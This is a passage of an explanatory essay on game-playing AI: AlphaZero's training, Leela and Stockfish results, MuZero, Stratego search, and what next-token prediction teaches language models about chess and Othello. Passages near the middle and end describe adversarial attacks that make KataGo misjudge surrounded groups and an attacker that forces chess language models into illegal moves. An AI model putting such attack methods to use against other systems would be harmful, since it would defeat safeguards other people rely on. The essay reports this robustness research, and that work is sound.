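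To learn chess, AlphaZero played 44 million games against itself, with 800 simulations per move. Training took nine hours and 700,000 steps, each on a batch of 4,096 positions. AlphaZero's rating, measured in games with one second per move, passed Stockfish 8's after 300,000 steps, or about four hours.

The four hours are a poor measure of the computation involved. DeepMind generated the games on 5,000 of Google's specialized AI chips, called TPUs, so four hours is 20,000 chip-hours, or more than two years on a single chip. If a game lasts 80 turns, the 44 million games required about 2.8 trillion simulations. At the reported 40 milliseconds per move, playing them would have taken the 5,000 chips nearly eight of the nine hours. A much smaller group of newer chips trained the network.

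AlphaZero started with random parameters, but DeepMind gave it the complete rules, which it used to list the legal moves, work out the position after each move, and recognize and score finished games. The developers also arranged the network's input as a grid like the board. They did not tell it that a queen is worth more than a pawn or which openings are good, but it found the twelve most popular human openings by itself.

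### The matches against Stockfish

In December 2017 DeepMind announced that AlphaZero had beaten Stockfish 8 in a 100-game match without losing a game. It won 25 games with White and three with Black.

Chess programmers objected to the conditions of AlphaZero's match against Stockfish. Both programs had exactly one minute per move, although Stockfish was designed to manage its own time and spend longer on difficult decisions. Stockfish ran on 64 processor threads but had only one gigabyte for its transposition table. At 70 million positions per second, that is about a quarter of a byte for each position examined in a minute, so the program would have had to keep overwriting useful results. It also played without an opening book, and the version was about a year old. Outsiders could check little for themselves because DeepMind published only ten of the games. Chess.com's report, *Google's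 AlphaZero Destroys Stockfish In 100-Game Match*, described the match as "closed-door".

DeepMind's reply came a year later, in the form of a longer match under different conditions:

| | 2017 match | 2018 match |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 100 | 1,000 |
| AlphaZero's wins, draws and losses | 28, 72, 0 | 155, 839, 6 |
| AlphaZero's score | 64% | 57% |
| Equivalent lead in Elo points | about 100 | about 50 |
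| Thinking time | 1 minute per move | 3 hours per game, plus 15 seconds per move |
| Stockfish's hardware | 64 threads | 44 processor cores |
| AlphaZero's hardware | 4 TPUs | 4 TPUs and 44 processor cores |

Stockfish could now manage its own time, and it ran on as many processor cores as in the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), widely treated as the unofficial world championship for engines. DeepMind also ran extra matches against a development version of Stockfish from January 2018, matches against a Stockfish with a strong opening book, and matches that started from the opening positions used in the 2016 TCEC final. AlphaZero won all of them convincingly, according to the 2018 paper by Silver and colleagues. In *AlphaZero*, their announcement of the results, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) noted that DeepMind released 210 of the chess games this time.

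The rematch answered the main objections to the first match and is much better evidence. AlphaZero's lead was only half as large, which suggests that the original conditions had hurt Stockfish, although DeepMind had also updated AlphaZero in the meantime. The two programs still could not be compared on neutral hardware, because Stockfish could not use TPUs and AlphaZero would have been very slow without them. DeepMind gave each program the kind of machine it was designed for, but nobody can say exactly how many processor cores would be a fair equivalent to four TPUs.

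The result also applies only to older versions of Stockfish, because both matches took place before Stockfish adopted NNUE. DeepMind never released AlphaZero, so nobody else could test it against later engines, and Leela Chess Zero was tested against them instead.

### Leela and Stockfish up to 2026

Volunteers started Leela Chess Zero in January 2018 to recreate AlphaZero as an open-source program. By mid-2025, their computers had played over 2.5 billion training games. In its first season of the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), in spring 2018, Leela won one of 28 games, and only because the opponent crashed. A year later it beat Stockfish in the 100-game final, with 14 wins, 7 losses and 79 draws. It won the title again in early 2020.

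Stockfish has won every TCEC season since mid-2020, a streak that began shortly before it adopted NNUE. Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* (2026) reports 12 consecutive titles. In the 2025 final, Stockfish beat Leela with 36 wins, 21 losses and 43 draws, a lead of about 50 Elo points. The final had fewer draws than AlphaZero's matches because the organizers choose unbalanced openings, which give one side a real chance to win.

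Leela now uses a transformer instead of AlphaZero's convolutional network, in which each layer combines information from neighboring squares. Convolution works well for Go, where stones mostly affect their neighbors, but in chess a bishop can attack a piece on the other side of the board. The transformer treats the 64 squares as tokens, so attention can link any two squares in one layer. Leela's developers added a component that adjusts these links to the position, for example by giving less weight to distant squares when pawns block the lines between them.

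In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) compared a transformer of 191 million parameters with an older convolutional network of 195 million, running both with Leela's search. Over 2,000 games at each of three speeds, the transformer was more than 100 Elo points stronger at every speed. For comparison, they put Stockfish's gain from version 16 to version 17, which took 14 months, at about 46 points. Since the two Leela networks were almost the same size, the transformer's advantage came mostly from how it was organized and trained.

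Monroe and colleagues trained these newer networks on stored self-play games from an earlier Leela run, rather than in AlphaZero's continuous cycle. The networks learned to predict the search's move preferences and the game results. In early experiments, it made almost no difference whether a convolutional network or a transformer had guided the search in those games. The team concluded that the strength of the searching player matters much more than the type of network behind it.

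Leela, using transformer networks, beat Stockfish 8.5–7.5 in the final of the TCEC Cup in January 2023 and won two larger TCEC tournaments in 2024. Stockfish already had NNUE by then, so these were real successes, but a one-point margin over 16 games doesn't show that Leela was the stronger engine. Stockfish has kept winning the long finals, which are better evidence of strength.

In 2026 Leela missed the TCEC final. Reckless, a newer engine that uses alpha-beta search and NNUE like Stockfish, took its place, as Chessdom reports in *Reckless breaks a duopoly in a historic computer chess shake-up*. Stockfish beat Reckless with 41 wins, 23 losses and 36 draws. That November, Leela lost the TCEC Cup final to Stockfish by 12.5 to 11.5.

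Alpha-beta search with a small, fast network therefore has an advantage in 2026. But these results don't show which method would be better with equally good training, because Stockfish's network learned from positions that Leela evaluated.

Leela's larger network also evaluates some positions more accurately than Stockfish's search does. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) describes a game in which Leela was losing but built a fortress, a defensive setup that the opponent cannot break through despite having more material. After searching 11 billion positions, Stockfish still put its advantage at the equivalent of seven pawns. Its evaluation stayed above three pawns for more than 100 moves, but the game was a draw. Without search, a Leela-style network gave a draw a 76% probability and put 93% of its policy on the only move that held the position. Fortresses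 are hard for search because every line ends with the stronger side still ahead on material, and the draw may lie beyond any depth the search can reach. Monroe and Chalmers chose this game as an illustration, so it can't be used to estimate how often Stockfish makes such mistakes.

### MuZero and learned rules

AlphaZero's search depends on a program that applies the rules perfectly. MuZero, DeepMind's next system, searches with a learned model of the game. Schrittwieser and colleagues divided the model into three parts. The first converts the current board into a list of numbers. The second takes a list and a possible move, then produces the list for the next position, along with any points scored. The third takes any list and produces a policy and an evaluation, as AlphaZero's network does for a real position.

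To train the model, the program gives it a position from a finished game and the next five moves played. At each step, the program compares the model's predictions with the search's move preferences, the result of the game and any points scored. The lists of numbers only have to contain what the model needs for its predictions, so they don't have to describe a board.

MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and was slightly stronger at Go. It still needed the real rules outside its search to determine the results of its training games and the legal moves in the current position. It did not use them to check which moves were legal in the imagined positions that followed.

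In Go, MuZero's learned model was accurate enough that the program benefited from searches about 100 times longer than those used in training. MuZero also set a new record across 57 Atari games, but more search helped only a little there, and the gains stopped at around 100 simulations per move. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest this was because the model was less accurate for Atari than for Go.

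## Why engines surpass human experts in closed games, and where they still fail

Chess and Go programs avoid the trouble MuZero had with Atari, because a computer can apply the full rules of these games without error. That is one of five conditions that chess and Go meet and most other tasks do not:

- A program can simulate the rules exactly and cheaply.
- The state is complete, so neither player has hidden information.
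- The list of legal moves is short.
- The rules determine the result.
- An opponent of equal strength is always available.

### What each condition contributes

Exact simulation makes deep search and millions of training games possible. AlphaZero needed only computation to generate its 44 million chess training games, and every position in them was legal. If a simulator got each move right only 99% of the time, it would simulate a 40-move line without error only 67% of the time. A search would then choose some moves because of the simulator's mistakes.

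When both players can see the full state of the game, a position's value doesn't depend on what either player knows or suspects. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) explains that the right approach in chess and Go is then, in principle, simply to choose the move that leads to the position with the highest value.

When the list of legal moves is short, the network can assign each move a probability and the search can return to any of them later. Ten turns of Go, with 250 legal moves each, allow about 10²⁴ sequences, whereas a short sentence of ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 10⁵⁰ possible sequences.

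The rules determine the result of every finished game, so each game provides a training target that doesn't depend on anyone's judgment. For example, a checkmate counts as a win even if every grandmaster thought the winner's position was hopeless.

Game results are more informative when the opponents are equally strong. If a player wins half its games, each result carries one bit of information. If it loses 99%, the average falls to 0.08 bits, and the results give little indication of which moves were better. In self-play the opponent improves at the same rate as the player, so the training examples progress from easy to hard, as Plaat points out. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, had to arrange this progression themselves when they trained a new network to beat KataGo, a leading open-source Go program. A network with random parameters would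 have lost almost every game against the full-strength program, so they started it against older, weaker versions and moved it to stronger ones as its win rate rose.

### Why human skill is not a ceiling

A network trained only to copy expert moves is also trained to copy their mistakes. AlphaZero's training targets come from self-play, so they contain no human opinion. Suppose every grandmaster wrongly believes that a certain sacrifice is bad. A network trained on their games would learn to avoid it, but a program that learns from self-play would occasionally try it and, if it works, come to favor it.

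The original AlphaGo learned from 30 million positions from human games before it began self-play. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) recounts, AlphaGo Zero showed a year later that none of this human data was necessary.

AlphaZero learned chess through self-play, without studying human games, yet it rediscovered much of what people knew about the game and then went beyond it. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found that many human chess concepts emerged in the network during training.

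### How large the gap is

*PAWN* gives Stockfish 18 an estimated rating of 3692, about 900 points above a world-class human rating of 2800. By the Elo formula, the human would score 0.6% of the points, or about one draw in 85 games. However, engines earn such ratings almost entirely against other engines, so the two ratings come from different pools of players.

Handicap games, known as odds games, allow a direct comparison between engines and people with known ratings. The engine starts without one of its pieces. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler, writing about a 2024 match between Leela and the grandmaster David Navara, explains that playing the best moves matters much less in odds games than keeping the position tense, even if that means giving up another pawn or two. Volunteers have therefore built special versions of Leela for these games.

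| Opponent | Leela's handicap | Time per player | Score (Leela first) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awonder Liang, December 2024 | Knight | Mostly 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds per move | 9.5–4.5 |
| Hikaru Nakamura, May 2025 | Knight | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds per move | 14–2 |
| Hikaru Nakamura, later match | Rook | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds per move | 9.5–4.5 |
| Grandmasters in the world top 50, from February 2025 | Rook | Mostly 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds per move | 44.5–14.5 |
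| 17 players in Jerusalem, November 2025 | Rook | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds per move | 22–9 |
| Jeffery Xiong, March 2026 | Queen, for the opponent's knight | 3 minutes, plus 1 second per move | 14–20 |

Nakamura, one of the world's best players at fast chess, expected the rook handicap to make more of a difference, according to the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who runs the odds programs on his home computers, in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes the open challenge that Xiong won, in which the program gave up its queen and the human only a knight. Several grandmasters and nine international masters (the title below grandmaster) tried it at the time limit in the table, and only Xiong finished with a winning score.

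These were mostly very fast games, and people do much better with more time. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) summarizes Liang's match, which included ten games with three minutes per player plus two seconds per move. He lost six of those and drew four. In the match's other four games, he won one and drew three.

The Jerusalem event tested the rook handicap at a classical time limit. The humans had an average rating of 2166, well below grandmaster level. Leela played at blitz speed, running up to 12 games at once on a single graphics card, and scored 71%. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) gives it a performance rating of 2321, compared with 2909 in the blitz games against top-50 grandmasters. Nobody beat it with an accuracy below 97%, as measured with Stockfish, and some players lost with 90–92%.

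From these results, the tournament report estimates that Leela would be evenly matched in classical games against a player rated about 2400 at rook odds, and against a strong grandmaster rated about 2600 at knight odds. The knight estimate has much less support from this event, because Leela played only two knight-odds games there and won both. Even so, an extra knight should be worth far more than 200 or 300 rating points between two strong humans, so the gap between engine and human at classical speed is still very large.

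Kaufman (2025) guessed in the forum discussion *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* that the knight-odds network would win every normal game against any human, except perhaps for one draw in many thousands. That would be a larger gap than the rating formula implies. No match has tested his guess, but a network built to keep positions complicated could well draw fewer games than an ordinary engine.

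### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) tested whether top players could learn ideas from AlphaZero. If engines owed their lead entirely to faster calculation, there would be little for people to learn from them.

They represented a concept as a vector v, a list of weights for the numbers that one layer of AlphaZero's network produces. For a position with layer output z, the weighted sum v·z measures how strongly the concept is present. The team compared the line that AlphaZero's search preferred with lines it had rejected, and looked for a vector with as little total weight as possible that satisfied

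v·z (preferred line) ≥ v·z (rejected line)

at each step. For concepts that a plan avoids, they reversed the inequality.

The researchers kept a concept vector only if an earlier version of AlphaZero, which rarely chose the right moves in the relevant positions, could learn the concept from examples. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates. The researchers then discarded 27.1% of the rest because positions from human games could account for them too well.

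Four top grandmasters, all with current or former world championship titles, took part in the final test. Each solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new puzzles on the same concepts. They received no names or descriptions for the concepts.

| Grandmaster | Correct before study | Correct after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
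| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and then retreated it to e3. The advanced pawn weakened Black's king, so White could give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still stand better. The same sacrifice would lose with the pawn on its original square. Players already knew about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, but not about combining them in this way.

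Schut and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's, and they had no comparison group of grandmasters who hadn't studied the solutions. They acknowledge that the lessons may have encouraged the players to look for strange moves in general. They describe the result as a proof of concept, which seems right for a study with four players and about 50 puzzles per phase. The evidence in Go comes from a wider group of players. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Shin and colleagues that found human play had improved since AlphaGo.

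### How a weak player beats KataGo

Superhuman play can still be far from perfect. Each new version of Stockfish beats the previous one, so the previous one must have been making mistakes. Such mistakes are usually too subtle for people to exploit, but Wang and colleagues found mistakes in the play of the Go engine KataGo that an amateur could understand.

Researchers trained an attacker with an AlphaZero-style method, but it played against a fixed copy of KataGo instead of against itself. At KataGo's turns in the search tree, the attacker used KataGo's network to predict the reply. The attacker could therefore learn which positions KataGo misjudged without learning to play Go well.

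The first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. This attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search. The researchers then prohibited such passes, and the attacker lost all 1,000 test games. They repeated the training against the protected program and got a different attack, which also worked against the original KataGo with search.

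In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The new attacker builds a small group, lets KataGo surround it with a ring of stones, and then surrounds the ring. KataGo has many chances to save the ring, but it typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The attacker loses to human amateurs, who notice the danger.

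With 4,096 simulations per move, KataGo is much stronger than any human, yet the attacker won 97% of games against it. At 10 million simulations, which take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games. A Go expert on the team learned the method from game records and, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of his games against a KataGo bot online. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would make a human professional virtually certain to win.

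Search didn't solve the problem because most positions KataGo examines that are reached from a position with a ring also contain the ring, so their evaluations share the error. Search can correct the evaluation when it reaches the capture, which may explain why KataGo detects the danger so late.

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its self-play games from ring positions. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defense and two others. Training on ring positions stopped the original attacker, but new attackers found variations that worked:

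| KataGo version | Simulations per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, no special training | 4,096 | 97% |
| 2022, no special training | 10 million | 72% |
| December 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023, trained on ring positions | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024, more such training | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds against new attackers | 65,536 | 42% |

The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the same research. The researchers trained separate attackers for the different versions, so the higher rate in May 2024 doesn't mean that KataGo had become easier to beat. They also found an attack without a ring, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. This attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 simulations, but became much less effective when KataGo searched more.

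For the second defense, the team alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. After nine rounds, KataGo beat the earlier attackers in nearly every game, but the ninth attacker still won 42% of its games. A separate attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computation, won 81% at 512 simulations. At 4,096 simulations it won 4%, so this defense did make attacks require more computation.

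The researchers also trained a Go program with a transformer in place of KataGo's convolutional network, and it still lost to ring attacks. That makes self-play a likelier cause than the convolutional network. Self-play is efficient because the program trains against an equal opponent, but that opponent has the same network and therefore the same blind spot. If neither side can attack a ring, neither loses for building one, so the results never correct the evaluation.

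People can learn to watch for surrounded rings of any shape. KataGo's network learned to handle the examples in its training but did not generalize well to new variations. A learned evaluation can therefore be superhuman in positions that arise in normal play and much worse than an amateur's in positions that an opponent deliberately seeks out.

### Searching when the pieces are hidden

Stratego lacks one of the five conditions, a complete state. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's flag. A piece's type stays hidden until it fights another piece. There are more than 10³³ possible arrangements, compared with 1,326 possible hands in Texas hold'em poker. Earlier search methods for games with hidden information need more computation as the number of possibilities grows, which made them impractical for Stratego.

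Hidden pieces also make the value of a move depend on how often the player bluffs. Advancing a weak piece as if it were strong can frighten an opponent, but only if the player also advances strong pieces that way, so a good player has to randomize. An AlphaZero-style search that looks only for the best move doesn't account for this.

Sokota and colleagues built a Stratego program called Ataraxos, which learns from self-play without human games. One network arranges the pieces, and another provides a policy and an evaluation during play. A third, the belief network, predicts the opponent's hidden pieces from what the player can see. The researchers could train it because the simulator knows the true pieces in every self-play game. In the match described below, Ataraxos chose a move as follows:

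1. The belief network generated many possible sets of hidden pieces, with likelier sets appearing more often.
2. For each candidate move, the program played the game forward from these possible positions, using its policy for both sides. It ran 1,000 such continuations, each up to 40 turns long.
3. The network evaluated the positions at the end, and the program averaged the evaluations for each candidate.
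4. The program shifted its policy toward the moves with higher averages, then drew a move at random from the new probabilities.

In the last step, a penalty keeps the new policy close to the old one. Leaving out a second, much weaker penalty, the rule is

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(value / 0.02)

where the program rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose two moves each have a probability of 0.5, and the search values them at 0.30 and 0.32 (invented numbers). Their new probabilities are 0.27 and 0.73. The program prefers the better move but still plays the other one often enough to be hard to predict.

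Sokota and colleagues measured the effect of this restraint. Ataraxos had a rating of 2095 without search and 2218 with it. When they removed the penalty for departing from the network's policy, the rating fell to 1733, far below the version without search. In the search's continuations, both sides play like the network, so an unrestrained search exploits quirks of that network that other opponents don't share.

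Search added only 123 points to Ataraxos's rating, compared with more than 2,000 to AlphaGo Zero's. The ratings aren't directly comparable, because randomness compresses rating differences in Stratego. But Ataraxos's search also imitates a single step of training, so it can't keep improving with more computation.

Ataraxos won 15, lost one and drew four of its 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion whom Sokota and colleagues call the most decorated Stratego player of all time. Niemeijer had three weeks, knew that the program would not adapt to him, and received extra money for each win or draw. At the 2025 world championship, Ataraxos then won 38 of 40 demonstration games against attendees. Training it cost less than $8,000. Sokota and colleagues estimate that DeepNash, DeepMind's earlier Stratego program, cost at least $3 million to train, and it had not reached the level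 of the best humans.

The result is more convincing because Niemeijer had a chance to look for weaknesses, but 20 games are a weak test for flaws like KataGo's. Go players had used KataGo for years before Wang and colleagues trained an attacker that found the ring problem, and they knew of no one who had exploited it earlier. A similar attacker might find a comparable weakness in Ataraxos.

The same general method also produced strong programs for the cooperative card game Hanabi and the Chinese card game *dou dizhu*, so seeing the complete state of the game is less essential than it once seemed. The other four conditions still held in Stratego. The game has short lists of moves and definite results, the program had an equal opponent in self-play, and its simulator could process about 10 million board updates per second. Sokota and colleagues therefore hope for practical uses only in problems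 where people can build a fast and accurate simulator.

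## What next-token prediction trains a language model to do

Language models learn from the large amount people have written about medicine, law and everyday conversation, subjects for which nobody has a fast and accurate simulator. The first stage of their training, called pretraining, consists almost entirely of predicting the next token in existing text.

### How pretraining works

Because the target is always a single token, the cross-entropy loss depends only on the probability that the network gave to that token:

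loss = −log p(next token | text so far)

Training lowers the average of this loss over the collection of text. Nobody has to label the text, because the correct answer at each position is simply the next token. For "the cat sat on the mat", the inputs are "the cat sat on the" and the targets are "cat sat on the mat", the same words shifted by one place. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) points to the single line of code that makes this shift in nanoGPT, a small open-source training program. A transformer predicts the next token at every position in parallel, so a document of 1,000 tokens provides about 1,000 training examples at once. According to *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), most major models still share this training task and the same basic type of transformer.

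During training, the network predicts each token from the real text before it, even if its last prediction was very poor, but when it generates text, it has to continue from its own earlier output.

A setting called temperature controls how often the program draws less likely tokens. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so they add up to one. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. The toy model gave "all" a 44% chance of following "So long and thanks for". At a temperature of 0.5, that chance rises to 58%, while the chance of "that" falls from 8% to 2%. At temperatures close to zero, the program picks "all" almost every time.

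A chess engine can spend a second or an hour on a move, but a language model sends each token through the same layers, whether the next token is a comma or the answer to a long sum. Attention takes more work as the text gets longer, regardless of how hard the next token is to predict. The model can do more computation only by writing more tokens.

In ordinary sampling, the program draws each token without trying out what would follow each alternative. The model can write "no, that's wrong" a sentence later, but the mistake stays in the text and affects later predictions. Predicting several tokens at once, as in *Multi-Token Prediction via Self-Distillation* (2026), makes each step larger but does not add a search.

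The training loss has no term for the result of a game or task. If a chess record ends with "1-0", the model is trained to predict those characters like any other text, and the loser's moves count as much toward the loss as the winner's.

### The same loss with a different target

AlphaZero's policy loss has the same form, but its target comes from a search, while a language model's comes from what someone wrote.

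If the same position appears in thousands of game records, the model's average training target for that position is the share of players who chose each move. *Foundation-Preserving Optimization in Generalized Eigenspace* (2026) proves more generally that the average next-token loss equals a constant that depends only on the data, plus a measure of how far the model's probabilities are from those of the data. The loss is therefore lowest when the model's probabilities match the data's exactly.

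Take a position in which people play move A 60% of the time, B 35% and C 5%. A search of the same position gives C 90% of its visits, A 6% and B 4%. One network learns from the human games and another from the search, and both learn their targets perfectly (the numbers are invented):

| Network | Policy for A, B and C | Loss on the human moves | Loss on the search's visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on human games | 60%, 35%, 5% | 0.82 | 2.77 |
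| Trained on search | 6%, 4%, 90% | 2.82 | 0.39 |

The first network gives the highest probability to A and the second to C. Neither result is a training error, since 0.82 and 0.39 are the lowest losses the two targets allow. If C is the best move, the first network would play better chess with the second network's policy, but its loss would more than triple, and further training would move it back to A.

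The first network is better at predicting what a person will do. It would also be better at choosing a move if the search were wrong about C, as KataGo's search is wrong about surrounded rings.

AlphaZero's targets can also improve along with its network, while the human games remain at 60, 35 and 5 however good the network becomes.

### Finding the board inside the model

Few game positions appear in thousands of records. Most long texts occur once in the training data, if at all, so a model can't predict their next token by counting how earlier copies continued. It needs a more general method, such as keeping track of the board when the text is a game record.

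In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues tested this with Othello, a game in which players place discs on an 8×8 board and flip any opposing discs trapped in a line between two of their own. They trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. They gave it only the moves, each represented by one of 60 tokens, without the rules or a picture of the board. After training, its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training.

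Memorizing games could not explain why the model almost always predicted legal moves. Another model, trained on data that left out every game starting with one of the four possible first moves, still made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time when tested on ordinary games.

Researchers used probes to look for a representation of the board inside the network. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a fact, such as the color of the disc on a square, from the numbers inside another network. Their best probe got 98.3% of squares right, compared with about 75% for the same kind of probe on a network with random parameters.

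That probe was itself a small neural network, which raises the worry that it had computed the board itself from a list of moves. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) largely removed this worry. A linear probe, which can only take weighted sums, had done badly at telling black discs from white ones. When trained instead to tell the discs of the player about to move from the opponent's, it got up to 99.6% of squares right.

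*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) compares these scores with a baseline that labels each disc by who placed it and ignores flips, which gets about 80% of squares right. The linear probe for black and white scored 74%, below this baseline, so it provides no evidence that the model tracks flips. The probe for the player's own and the opponent's discs scored 99%, closing 92% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score.

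A probe can find information that a network never uses, so researchers also changed the model's internal numbers to flip the color of a disc on the board it represents. They then compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Nanda and colleagues report an average of 2.7 errors per position without the edit and 0.1 with it, which shows that the model was using its internal board to choose moves.

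However, the model did not always need the whole board to find the legal moves. Late in the game, it often computed them in an earlier layer than the complete board, perhaps because most of the remaining empty squares were legal anyway. It also couldn't replay the game one move at a time, because a game has up to 60 moves and the network has only eight layers.

Some of this knowledge comes from training on later predictions, not only the immediate next one. In normal training, later predictions use the computation done at earlier tokens, so errors in those predictions also change the earlier computation. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) compared a normal Othello model with a short-sighted one, in which training shaped the computation at each token only for the prediction made there. The short-sighted model was worse at predicting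 moves and represented the board much less clearly.

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the Othello test with seven types of language model, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. They recovered the board with up to 99% accuracy without training on labeled boards.

### A chess model that also estimates the players' skill

Human chess games, unlike random Othello games, involve players of varying skill. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained a 50-million-parameter transformer to predict the next character in the records of 16 million Lichess games. It made legal moves 99.8% of the time and won 64% of its games against Stockfish 16 at its weakest setting, which is rated roughly 1300 Elo. In a sample of 100 games, every game had a move sequence that was absent from the training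 data by the tenth turn.

A linear probe on Karvonen's chess-playing language model identified the contents of 99.6% of squares, compared with 75% on a random network. Karvonen then deleted pieces from the model's internal representation of the board without changing the game record. This raised the share of the model's moves that were legal on the altered board from 41% to 92%.

The model also contained an estimate of the players' skill. A probe could tell players rated below 1550 from those above 2050 with about 90% accuracy, compared with 69% on a network with random weights. Skill has nothing to do with the rules, but estimating it helps the model predict moves, because weak and strong players often choose different moves in the same position.

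Next-token prediction can also make the model play worse than it could. When a game started with 20 random moves, the model won only 17% of its games against the same Stockfish setting. Karvonen took the difference between the model's internal numbers in games by strong and weak players and added it during play, which raised the win rate to 43%. In games from the normal starting position, the same change raised the win rate only from 70% to 72%. Karvonen's explanation is that a record full of random moves looks like a game between weak players, so the model predicts weak moves. Training an engine to win does not reward it for matching the level of earlier moves.

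### Testing the rules with an opponent

A chess model can make legal moves almost all the time in ordinary games and still have large gaps in what it has learned of the rules. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 chess models on move records and then tried to make them play illegal moves. In ordinary test games, the models trained on the largest datasets made legal moves 99.75% to 99.98% of the time. The attacker played only legal moves, each time choosing the one after which the model gave the highest probability to an illegal reply.

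The attacker forced an illegal move in 97% of games against a standard next-token model trained on 10 million random games. A model trained on 16 million human games failed in just under 40%, but those games began with openings from its training data. When games began with 20 random moves instead, it failed in 67%, and with 60 random moves it failed in 86%. Balogh and Jelasity suggest that the model had looked reliable because its moves led games toward familiar positions. None of the 24 models had fully learned the rules. An engine can't fail this way because ordinary program code generates its legal moves.

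Balogh and Jelasity also found that in most of their models, the board read out by a probe had little effect on the next move. The apparent conflict with Karvonen's result may come from where each experiment looked. Balogh and Jelasity's probe read the last layer, while Karvonen's was most accurate at layer 12 of 16. A network could use the board in its middle layers and depend on it little by the end. Together, the results suggest that prediction alone can teach a network to work out a detailed board and use it, but that what the network learns is less reliable than the rules themselves, especially in positions unlike its training data.

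### How a model can outplay the people it copies

In the example with moves A, B and C, imitation preserved a mistake that most people made. But if people make different mistakes, a model trained to imitate them can play better than any one of them.

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on Lichess games in which no player was rated above a certain limit. They estimated each model's strength from 300 games against three weakened settings of Stockfish.

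| Highest rating in the training games | Model's rating at a temperature near zero |
|---|---|
| 1000 | about 1450–1500 |
| 1300 | about 1500 |
| 1500 | no clear gain over 1500 |

At a temperature of 1, the models did not outplay the players whose games they were trained on. Zhang and colleagues prove that this must be so under simple assumptions. If every player is equally likely to have supplied the move in any position, a perfectly trained model reproduces the average of the players' policies, which can't be better than the best player's policy.

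Lowering the temperature makes the model favor the players' most common move. Suppose each player finds the best move 40% of the time and makes any particular mistake no more than 15% of the time. At a temperature of 1, the model also finds the best move 40% of the time. Near zero, it finds the best move almost every time, because no single mistake is as common.

The model trained on games by players rated up to 1000 gained most of its advantage in a few positions where avoiding a blunder mattered a lot. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the model with a limit of 1500 did not improve because stronger players make more similar choices. They measured less variety in the 1500 model's training games, which fits this explanation. They say their results show errors being removed but give no evidence of new abstract reasoning.

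Sampling at a temperature near zero works like a majority vote, so it doesn't correct mistakes that most players make. If 60% of players choose move A, the model plays A every time. It never plays the better move C, which the human players chose once in 20 games.

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, tested the voting idea outside chess, using facts about fictional people and places. They created 100 simulated experts, each of whom had only 20% of the facts right and made independent random errors about the rest. A language model trained on the experts' writing answered over 80% of questions correctly at a temperature of zero. The correct answer usually won with only a fifth of the votes because the wrong votes were scattered over many answers. At a temperature of 1, the model's accuracy stayed close to the experts'.

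They describe two other ways a model can outdo its sources. The first depends on people writing mostly about what they know. If lawyers write most of the text about law and cryptographers most of the text about codes, the model can learn each subject from the better source and end up with a wider range than any single writer. The second is to combine facts from different writers. One writer may know where a person was born and another may know who governs that city, so a model that learns both facts might answer a question that neither writer could.

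A pretrained model can combine what it has learned in new ways, so it is not strictly limited to what people already know. But the pretraining loss favors a correct new combination over a wrong one only if someone has written the answer down. AlphaZero can try a new idea in thousands of games and learn from the results.

### The three kinds of system compared

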